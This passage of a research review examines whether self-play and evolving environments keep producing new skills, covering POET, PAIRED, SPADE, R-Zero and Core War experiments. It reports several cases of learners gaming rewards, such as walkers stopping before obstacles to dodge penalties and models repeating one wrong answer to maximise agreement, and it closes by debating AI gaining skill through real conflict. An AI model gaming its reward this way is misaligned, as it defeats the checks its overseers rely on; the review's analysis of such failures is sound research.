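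Avida, a later system, also contains self-copying programs, but it normally gives each one its own protected memory and can reward programs with extra processor time for solving logic problems. In a thesis from Lenski's university, Wiser (2015) found that fitness in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments followed the same kind of power law as in the bacteria. If even the simplest environment produces such a curve, fitness that keeps rising is poor evidence that organisms are finding new strategies, because they may just be copying themselves a little faster each time.

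### Counting what lasts

Fitness curves can't show whether anything new has appeared, so Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting the new things instead. They introduced the idea in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (1992). A researcher first chooses what to count, such as genotypes or families of animals. Each type i gets a counter aᵢ, which in the simplest version goes up by one for every time step in which the type exists. If there are D types at time t, their mean activity is

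Ā(t) = (1/D) Σ aᵢ(t).

Selection tends to remove useless types, so a type that lasts has probably proved useful. Suppose four types have existed for 10, 20, 30 and 340 steps. Their mean activity is 100. If the same four types survive another 100 steps and nothing new appears, the mean rises to 200. The method therefore also measures new activity, which counts types only when they have just lasted long enough to seem useful.

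A type can also last by luck, so researchers run a "shadow" of the simulated world that has the same pattern of births and deaths, but in which the types that live and die are chosen at random. Only types that last longer than chance would explain count as adaptive.

In *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used diversity, new activity and mean activity to classify evolving systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They applied the test to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight and trade for resources, and to the fossil record of roughly the last 540 million years. Activity grew without any visible bound in the fossil record but not in Echo.

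Geb, a world built by Alastair Channon, passed the same test. Its organisms live on a grid, and evolved neural networks control how they move, fight and reproduce. Nobody sets them a goal. Channon classified Geb's evolution as unbounded, a rare result for an artificial world.

Bullock and Bedau call these statistics perhaps unique in artificial life, because they originated within the field and have lasted. But it is debatable whether a world that passes the test is open-ended, even apart from the limits of any finite run. The result can depend on what the researcher counts, and a family of animals is very different from a genotype in a computer. The fossil record is also biased, since more recent rocks tend to preserve more species.

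The most serious objection is that a type can be new, useful and long-lasting without being any more complex than the one it replaced. For example, a parasite might recognize its host by a long string of digits. Hosts could escape by changing one digit at a time, and each new string might last long enough to count as new activity. With enough digits, the statistics could show new activity for longer than anyone could run the program, even though the hosts did nothing but change digits. Researchers have to study the behavior of Geb's organisms to find out whether they do anything more interesting.

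### Why a simulated world might stall

The simplest explanation for the plateaus in artificial life is that the simulated worlds' physics is too limited. Sims's creatures had a single cube to fight over, and Tierra's language had 32 instructions. Real chemistry gives a cell an enormous number of ways to change, even in a monotonous environment. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment got the same ingredients every day and still improved for tens of thousands of generations, so fixed rules don't always lead to an early plateau.

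Population size may explain part of the difference. Each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria by the end of the day, while Sims typically used 300 creatures and Tierra's memory had room for a few hundred programs. A small population tries fewer mutations and can lose a useful one by chance. Yet the miners that Bejjani and colleagues evolved in much larger simulated worlds changed little after clearing the beach, so a large population alone does not guarantee further novelty.

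An arms race can stop even when both sides could still improve, because further improvement would harm them in other ways. The bacteria in Hall and colleagues' experiment could presumably have evolved still broader resistance, but it would have slowed their growth too much. Software agents face a milder version of this tradeoff, since a neural network can retain an old defense without growing more slowly, although its capacity and training time are limited.

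The remaining explanation is that organisms in most simulated worlds can't become part of the environment for others. In nature, trees give birds places to nest, and every new species is a possible host for parasites. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that any one pair of enemies probably keeps interacting for only a limited time, and that much of the fast evolution happens when a parasite moves to a new host. On this view, evolution in nature avoids a permanent plateau partly because the opponents keep changing. Sims's creatures could only push each other away from the same cube, but Tierra's programs could live off one another. This may explain why a world as simple as Tierra produced parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters.

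These explanations are hard to test against one another because nature differs from the simulations in all four ways at once, with richer physics, larger populations, different trade-offs, and organisms that alter the environment for others. A fair comparison would change one of these at a time and continue each run until novelty stopped.

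## Can the environment be made to grow with the agents?

XLand kept giving agents new tasks, but a program assembled them all from a fixed set of parts. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved the environments, creating each new one by modifying a copy of one that an agent could already handle.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

POET trains simulated walkers, each with two legs, four motors and a small neural network to control them. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, and a program then repeats three steps:

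1. Copy some of the courses whose walkers score at least 200, and change the copies at random, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
2. Train every walker on its own course.
3. Test the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the walker that trains there, replace that walker with a copy of the visitor.

A new course joins the population only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. The population holds 20 courses, and once it is full, new ones replace the oldest. The walkers have no opponents, so all their new problems come from the courses.

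The third step, called transfer, proved essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move on its knees, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. A copy started on a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled but learned to stand up and jump after several hundred iterations. The program then moved this walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. Leibo and colleagues expected changing opponents to free learners from local optima, and in this run a change of landscape did so.

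When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Training a new walker directly on a difficult course also failed. On three such courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers passed 230, the score that counts as success. The failed walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling.

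### One encoding ran out and another did not

The designers fixed in advance what a course could contain, although the paper's subtitle refers to "endlessly" generating environments. Five features described each course, each with a maximum value: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The program draws a course by running the network at every position. Mutations can add units and connections to the network, so the landscapes can become more and more intricate.

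The program could no longer measure a course's novelty by comparing stump heights, so it compared how the walkers ranked. If walker A beats B and B beats C on two courses, those courses pose much the same challenge. If C comes first on a third course because it lifts its legs high enough to step over stumps, that course tests something new.

The researchers measured progress by counting the new environments that a run had both created and solved. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, including retired ones, and if some walker eventually solves it. This excludes impossible courses and courses that old walkers have already mastered.

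The count at first rose about as fast with the old encoding as with the new one, but with the old encoding it leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. With the new encoding, it kept rising almost in a straight line until the run ended at 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because walkers took longer to master the harder courses.

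This is unusually good evidence of exhaustion outside board games. The original system made little further progress in the 40,000 iterations after it stalled, while the enhanced version, with its richer set of landscapes, kept producing problems that similar walkers could solve. The enhanced version also had the new measure of novelty and a stricter test for transfers, so the comparison is not quite clean. But when Wang and colleagues tried these two changes separately with the old encoding, the courses were as varied and difficult as before. Reaching that level took 82% more computation with the new measure and 20% less with the stricter test. The encoding is therefore the most likely reason that the enhanced version kept going.

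The count shows that new problems and solutions kept appearing, but it doesn't show that any single walker kept improving. The walkers tend to specialize, so they may all fail a course only because none of them has practiced its particular mix of slopes and bumps. Pantè and colleagues also point out that POET has no clear way to apply what the population has learned to an unfamiliar task.

The new encoding widened the range of possible environments, but that range is still limited. The network returns one height for each position, so it can't produce a tunnel or a second walker, and the walker's body never changes. Wang and colleagues expect the count to level off once there is no new terrain that the walker could physically cross. They attribute this to the domain and argue that the algorithm could continue in a domain without such limits.

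### Choosing levels by regret

POET relies on score limits that people set by hand. If a generator is instead rewarded whenever the agent fails, the surest way to earn that reward is to build impossible levels, such as a maze with its goal walled off. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by adding a second agent.

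Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, which is the agent that the researchers care about, and an antagonist that plays the same levels. The generator earns the regret, which is the difference between their scores:

regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ),

where θ is the level and U(agent, θ) is the reward that the agent earns there. Strictly, regret compares an agent with the best possible player. Nobody knows that player's score, so the antagonist stands in for it. The antagonist is on the generator's side and also earns the regret, while the protagonist earns its negative.

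Suppose that an agent can earn up to 1 for reaching the goal, and earns more if it gets there quickly. With some invented scores, the generator's choices might look like this:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator does best with the short detour, which is the easiest maze that gives the protagonist trouble. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, regret falls and the generator has to build a harder maze.

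The generator placed the walls, the goal and the starting point on a grid. Under PAIRED, the mazes that the protagonist solved grew longer during training. They did not when the walls were random or when the generator was rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes that a person had designed. PAIRED's agents did clearly better than the others but still failed most trials, solving a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained in random mazes solved neither, and agents trained with the generator that was rewarded for their failures solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and the harder maze in none.

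The second row of the table also points to a weakness. A solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet has zero regret, just like an impossible one. If both agents share a blind spot, as KataGo and its copies did, the generator isn't rewarded for building the levels that would expose it. The curriculum could then stop because of a learner limit.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist cooperate perfectly, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible. This guarantee of robustness is useful, but the generator stops producing new challenges at equilibrium. It can also adjust only the parameters that developers give it.

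### Matching levels with opponents

In a competitive game, a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. An open arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while a maze of corridors may be hardest against one that defends. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses the level and the opponent together.

They give an example with four levels and three opponents. Level 3 has the highest regret averaged over the opponents, at 0.4, and opponent C has the highest averaged over the levels, at 0.35. A program that chooses the level and the opponent separately will therefore pair level 3 with opponent C, which gives a regret of 0.4. Level 1 with opponent A gives a higher regret, 0.6, although both look easy on average.

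MAESTRO keeps past versions of the agent as opponents. A random generator proposes levels, and for each opponent MAESTRO saves the levels with the highest estimated regret, meaning those where the agent has the most to gain. It then trains the agent mainly against the opponent whose saved levels include the one with the highest regret, while giving every other opponent a minimum share of the games.

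Samvelyan and colleagues tried this in a game of laser tag and a two-car race where drivers can push and block each other. They tested the agents in 13 hand-designed arenas and on 21 tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents did better overall than agents trained with any of six combinations of older methods. On a smaller set of four arenas and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the arena or track being tested. Practice elsewhere also prepared XLand's hide-and-seek players surprisingly well.

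The opponents affected which levels were useful. At first, the laser-tag arenas grew larger and gained more walls. After stronger opponents joined the pool, MAESTRO shifted toward smaller arenas, where the players meet sooner and more often. An opponent can therefore keep a small world challenging after an agent has learned to navigate it.

MAESTRO still searched a space that people had defined, with walls on a grid or tracks drawn through 12 random points. The researchers compared the methods over a limited period of training, so the results show that MAESTRO's curriculum was better than the others, but not how long it could have kept agents improving.

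*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) makes the generator the opponent. Four defenders stand at one end of a board with ten lanes, and an attacker at the other end designs enemy units and sends them down the lanes. The attacker chooses each unit's properties, such as health, speed, damage and range, and stronger units use more of its energy. The attacker wins when a unit crosses the board or a defender dies, so the outcome of the game measures how good its units are.

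After 500 games, the attacker had learned to put a tough unit in front of a damaging one as a shield (98% of games) and to attack on both sides at once (94%). The defenders learned to spread out or to concentrate their fire. They survived for 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random.

Hill also ran a control that XLand lacked, training each side against an opponent that never learned. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps but spread out in only 13% of games. An attacker trained against random defenders used the shield in 21% of games. These results support the idea that mutual adaptation produced the strategies, but the attacker result is weaker evidence because those games lasted only 14 steps on average, which left the attacker less time to arrange its units.

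Five hundred games are too few to show that the generated challenges form an "effectively infinite stream", as the paper describes them, whereas the hide-and-seek agents played about 25 million games before they built their first fort. If every property takes whole-number values, the attacker can choose among nearly six billion combinations of unit and lane. As with XLand's many games, that number is a poor measure of strategic depth, because every unit here follows the same fixed routine of moving forward and attacking any defender within range.

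### Asking a foundation model for the next world

Code can describe far more than a list of obstacle heights. OMNI-EPIC (2024) uses foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to write new environments as programs. According to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a foundation model that does not learn during the process then accepts or rejects each new task based on how interesting it is.

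This loosens the limit set by the encoding, but makes progress depend on what the first model can generate and what the judge accepts. A judge that has learned from human writing what people find interesting could reject an odd task that would have taught the agent something useful. Pantè and colleagues add that the approach works only with simulators that let a program define new environments, and that OMNI-EPIC tried using video models to detect whether an agent had succeeded but found them too unreliable.

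Pantè and colleagues instead have their video model choose the next task, based on a recorded StarCraft II battle, the agents' win rate and a list of past tasks. In one case the agents never won, but the recording showed them gaining a large advantage before losing to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended the same task again, and the win rate rose to about 80%, an improvement that the earlier win rate alone gave no reason to expect.

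Each curriculum consisted of 16 tasks, with ten million steps of training on each. After the same amount of further training on each of three unfamiliar maps, the agents won 53%, 84% and 76% of their battles. When the model received text but no videos, the figures were 51%, 0% and 21%. However, the model only chose among 12 existing maps at different difficulty levels, against enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. Choosing tasks better can help agents learn more from a fixed set, but it doesn't create new environments.

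DeepMind has combined generated worlds with a model that judges the agent's performance. Its agent SIMA 2, built on the Gemini model, follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds. It has practiced in worlds from Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes from text descriptions. Gemini proposes tasks and estimates how well SIMA 2 has done, and the agent's recorded experience helps train its next version. Nobody has to program the objects or the scoring. But Genie 3 can keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, which rules out tasks with long-delayed consequences, and an error in Gemini's scoring could teach the agent the wrong behavior. DeepMind has shown that an agent can improve this way, but not that it can keep improving indefinitely.

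### SPADE and the designer that learns

SPADE trains the designer of the environments as well as the agent. One language model plays both roles. As designer, it writes a complete Python program with its own rules, responses and scoring, whereas many language models that train by self-play set each other single problems. It also writes a hint. As agent, it then plays the environment many times with the hint and many times without it. The designer's regret for environment e is

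r(e) = average score with the hint − average score without it.

In one environment about audio, the agent averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, which gives a regret of 0.35. The agent with the hint has the same role as the antagonist in PAIRED. If the hint makes no difference, the task is probably too easy or too hard to be worth practicing.

In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% comes from a rule that gives the highest reward when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time. So, as in POET, environments are judged largely by whether they fall within a difficulty range that people chose.

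The designer's input also includes passages from 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, and earlier environments that had high regret. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with 24 environments per step and a new set every four steps. Its average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles, none of which it had trained on. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on 400 human-engineered environments. The largest gains were on the puzzles, while scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point.

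The ablations are the most relevant results for plateaus. Without the documents, the designer began to repeat itself and at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Versions without the documents or without the memory of earlier environments peaked near step 111 and then got worse. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, helped until about step 175. The full system was still doing well late in the run, when the agent won 20% to 80% of the time in about a third of the environments. Adapting the environments postponed the decline, but the whole run was less than four times as long as the weakest version took to peak.

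A Python program can describe any world that a computer can simulate, so the encoding no longer sets a practical limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's ability still does. The designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express in the text it has room for. Training helped larger models more, by 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.1 at 30 billion, as one would expect if the designer's ability were the limit. Much of the variety also comes from documents that people wrote. The benchmarks measure skills that people already know how to test, so they would not show whether the agent had learned a new kind of skill.

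POET's rules for drawing courses stayed the same however well the walkers walked, but SPADE's designer and agent share one network, so training could improve the designer and raise the ceiling. During training, the share of physics tasks that revealed the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%, and the scoring programs began to distinguish more degrees of partial success, although the designer's instructions stayed the same. These changes suggest a better designer, but its reward favored tasks of this kind, and the original model may already have been able to write them. To find out whether the ceiling rises, researchers would have to continue the run until the agent stopped improving, then check whether the trained designer could write useful environments that the original model could not.

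## Does self-play among language models keep improving them?

The language model that plays both roles in SPADE had learned from a vast amount of text before it designed its first environment. The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model has already learned the rules of many games and advice on how to win them. It can write out a plan before making a move, or write an entire strategy as a computer program. Training can therefore begin with sensible attempts and needs far fewer games. But this makes plateaus harder to study, because an improvement may come from new learning or from earlier knowledge that the model has only now started to use.

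### Reasoning gains from three small games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card betting game called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, and a prompt specifies its role. At each turn, the network writes its reasoning and then its move. At the end of the game, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Training took 400 updates with 128 samples of play each, or about 51,000 samples.

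Some roles are easier than others. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for instance, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and train on the difference between the actual result R and that average:

A = R − b.

If the first player averages +0.4, its wins count as +0.6 and its losses as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

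They then tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
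| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for all five models, although imitation alone produced more than half of the gain for the two Qwen3 models. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games.

Liu and colleagues think that a three-card betting game, though it can't teach algebra, teaches habits of reasoning. For example, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which is certain to lose two. Late in training, the model worked through cases like this in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Another language model classified the reasoning. The habits appeared in both games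 and mathematics, but this doesn't establish that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

### Improving opponents and fixed ones

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed, to test whether the opponents had to keep improving. The learner's performance collapsed when its opponent moved at random. When it played against either of two fixed language models, the learner improved at first and then leveled off, and its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Its win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit this opponent's weaknesses. Hill's attackers and defenders likewise developed more elaborate strategies when both sides could learn.

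The evidence that self-play kept improving the model is weaker. The researchers had the model play against its version from 16 steps earlier, and it won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take these steady results as a sign of a continuing challenge, but two players who had both stopped improving would also each win about half their games. In Elo terms, the newer version's lead shrank from about 16 points to about 6. That may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that play was still improving quickly.

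Self-play on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker is unlikely to keep improving a language model, because both games have known solutions and a learner soon has nothing left to learn from them. The researchers chose 400 training steps after analyzing when training converged. More complex games might support longer runs.

### One role sets problems for the other

A model can invent its own problems instead of playing a fixed game. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write short Python programs and then solve problems based on them. In each problem, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits several input-output examples.

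The system gets the correct answer by running the program, so no person has to supply it. It also runs each program twice and rejects any whose outputs differ. Training can start from a single program that returns its input.

As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on s, the solver's average success over several attempts:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

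If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.125 for one solved seven times. It receives nothing for a problem the solver never solves, so its reward is highest for problems the solver can only just solve.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied a similar idea to mathematics questions that no program checks. They start with two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and train them in turn. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

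r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for asking questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which half the answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, one with 80% agreement earns 0.4, and one with complete agreement earns 0. The Solver then trains only on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

Both methods worked at first. *Absolute Zero* reports that the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. R-Zero raised the average mathematics scores of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by roughly 5 to 7 points.

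Much of the benefit came from practicing on self-made problems, whether or not the proposer was being trained to make them harder. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only as a solver, it achieved about four-fifths of the usual gain, although its proposals could still change because both roles used the same network. In R-Zero, training with an untrained Challenger produced about a third of the usual gain in the 4-billion-parameter model and two-thirds in the 8-billion one.

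### Gains that lasted three rounds

R-Zero improved models of several sizes at first, but all of them eventually got worse as Huang and colleagues continued training. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round of 15 Solver updates, while the largest, with 4 billion, improved for three rounds before it declined.

The majority vote may be part of the cause. If seven of the Solver's ten attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, the vote marks that answer as correct and the Solver earns reward for repeating it. This seems most likely to happen on questions at the edge of its ability.

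Absolute Zero checks its models' answers by running code. On tasks like those in training, its 3-billion-parameter model leveled off after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. Larger models could still improve on these kinds of problem, so the smallest had reached a learner limit.

### What enters the training set

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes collapse as the default outcome of self-play when either of two safeguards fails: control over what enters the training set, or a reward tied to reality. The study it cites for this found that control over the training set mattered much more.

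In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs as a proposer and predict their output as a solver. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. In others, almost anything the proposer wrote could enter. The researchers also varied whether the solver was rewarded for correct answers or for agreement, measured as the share of 16 answers that matched one another.

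They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, where every valid problem has a single whole-number answer. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | Under 1% | 50–58% |
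| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Even solvers rewarded only for agreement learned to give correct answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, every model in the Python experiment ended up far worse than before training.

The two rewards failed for different reasons. A model rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. Without the filter, it learned to do so within about 200 steps. When the reward was for correct answers, the training set filled with programs whose output could vary, for example because Python may print the items of a set in a different order each time. Such programs have no single right answer to learn. The tiny language excludes them, and models rewarded for correct answers in that language stayed near their starting level instead of collapsing.

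Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is the limiting factor for stability and that better rewards cannot replace it. This is true of the rewards they tested, but the distinction between filter and rewards is less sharp than it sounds, because the filter runs each program and so also ties training to something outside the model.

They then let a fraction of the failed programs through. When the filter admitted 20% of them, the model still solved 65% of the output-prediction problems, but at 40% it solved only 0.4%. Yet its average score over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so the collapse would not have been visible from that average alone.

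A strict filter kept training stable, but the model still stopped improving. When both roles' rewards used correct answers, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practicing on stored problems, until progress stopped at about step 440. Late in another stable run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training set. This is a learner limit, because the model could no longer invent enough valid problems of suitable difficulty even though the environment still allowed endlessly many other Python programs.

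Loosening the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. SPADE does something similar by giving its designer passages from documents, since Liu and colleagues argue that a model that relies only on itself can't pose challenges beyond its own knowledge.

The survey describes the same narrowing in other systems, where proposers settle on a small range of problems that earn reward. It also cites a coding experiment by Jianzhe Lin in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though a reliable check determined the reward. So a reliable check may be necessary for lasting improvement, but it isn't sufficient.

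Researchers have since extended these methods to other kinds of task. *J-Zero* (August 2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver so that the model can also practice tasks without checkable answers. It relies on a predefined set of preferences between pairs of answers. *LongZero* (October 2026) trains models without human data to reason over long texts. A wider range of tasks could postpone the shortage of new problems, but a judge trained alongside the other models could learn to approve bad answers.

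### New ability or better use of old knowledge?

Much of the evidence suggests that self-play mainly brings out abilities a model already has. In SPIRAL, the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0, and the one already trained to reason gained 1.4.

The game results support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 4-billion-parameter base model won 18.7% of games on average across six games, and self-play raised this to 59.5%. But an instruction-trained model won 57.6% without this self-play. In tic-tac-toe, the base model won only 17.5% of games, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model was probably making illegal moves or failing to answer in the required form, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to follow the format.

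In Absolute Zero, models that started with more ability also gained more. Average scores rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one. At 7 billion parameters, the coding model started behind the general one in mathematics but finished slightly ahead. These results fit the idea that self-play draws on what a model learned in earlier training, but more capable models might also acquire new skills faster.

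Chen and colleagues treat the question as open. One test is to give the original model a very large number of attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the trained model succeeds every time, training has made a rare success reliable. Problems that only the trained model solves would be better evidence of a new ability.

Each possibility can also lead to the other. Once a model can perform one difficult step reliably, it may start to succeed occasionally at tasks that need several such steps, and further training can make it reliable at those too. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became highly skilled through long self-play, but a language model whose performance declines after 45 updates has had little chance to do the same.

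### Programs that fight for memory

Competition can also improve strategies while the language model stays the same. Dharna, Lu and Clune introduced this approach in 2025 as foundation-model self-play, according to *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 work, language models wrote strategies as code for two-player games, including one in which a pursuer chases an evader across a flat surface. Because the strategies are code, a model can replace a pursuer that heads straight for its target with one that predicts where the target will go, all in one rewrite, whereas a neural network trained to play the game usually has to get there through many small changes.

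Digital Red Queen applies the idea to Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite one another's code, and the last one running wins. Some warriors use a strategy called bombing, in which they scatter instructions that stop any process that executes them. Others make many copies of themselves, or search for an enemy before attacking. Tierra's programs also share memory, but warriors have an explicit aim.

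The score rewards both survival and killing. A battle between two warriors awards two points at a steady rate, split equally among those still alive. If one dies halfway through, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half.

In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and edits old ones, and a simulator tests them against the champions of earlier rounds. An archive keeps the best warrior of each type, where the type depends on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. When Kumar and colleagues kept only one warrior at a time instead, the results were significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

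The baseline was a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, because each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it trained against.

Repeated rounds produced better all-round warriors. Over 96 runs with different starting warriors, later champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human warriors that they had not trained against, and one beat about 80% of them. Old opponents helped to prevent cycling here too, as the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face a long history of past champions instead of only the latest one.

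As the warriors improved, their results against the human warriors grew more similar across runs and changed less from round to round, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in different animals. The tendency was weak and visible only across many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

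Some of this convergence follows from the method. A new champion changes the opposition much less when a warrior already has 20 past champions to beat than when it has two. And warriors that beat most opponents will have similar results even if they fight differently. The comparison of code is also inconclusive, because it used a general measure of text similarity, which may reflect names and comments as well as strategy.

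Kumar and colleagues show that the warriors kept getting better against unfamiliar opponents, but they did not count how many new strategies appeared. One warrior they single out combined copying itself with bombing, both of which human players already used. GPT-4.1 mini never learned from the battles, so playing more rounds could not remove any limit on the kinds of warrior it could invent.

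## Do these results extend to real conflict?

The warriors in Core War can use only the instructions that the game provides. In a real conflict, people can build a new weapon, break a treaty or refuse to fight. This difference is the basis of an argument that AI systems could keep gaining skill by competing in the real world, even if contests in small simulated worlds stall. The argument has three premises:

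1. Competition draws out whatever skill an environment permits.
2. Real conflict permits skill without known limit, because rivals can invent tools and change the rules.
3. AI can practice in real conflict, or in a good enough simulation of it, on the scale that such learning needs.

If all three are true, competition should keep producing new skills for the foreseeable future. Baker and colleagues came close to this view when they introduced hide-and-seek. They wrote that competition in physical, open-ended worlds could eventually give agents "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills", although they considered their own game bounded.

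The argument works only if its premises are true of the same environment. Real conflict may be open-ended while the simulation an AI practices in is not.

### Does competition draw out every skill a world permits?

KataGo never learned the ring attack through self-play, and agents that had learned to forage in Neural MMO performed far worse than a simple hand-written program. Either case refutes the claim that competition produces whatever skill an environment permits.

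The best reply is that these learners were not yet good enough, and would find what they missed with more compute or more varied opponents. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gigaflow, Apple's driving simulator. Simulated cars were tested on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably. Anyone who had stopped at 5 billion steps could have taken the failures in the leftmost lane for a lasting limit, when the cars only needed more training.

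This reply supports the weaker premise that competition draws out skills a learner can reach in small steps, each of which already helps it win. Those steps can add up to a lot of skill. But strategies that pay off only when complete, like the largest forts that the hiders never built around their food, may stay out of reach in an open-ended world too. Competition also has to continue, and a war that destroys one side ends it, just as an arms race in nature ends when one species drives the other extinct.

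### Does real conflict have a limit?

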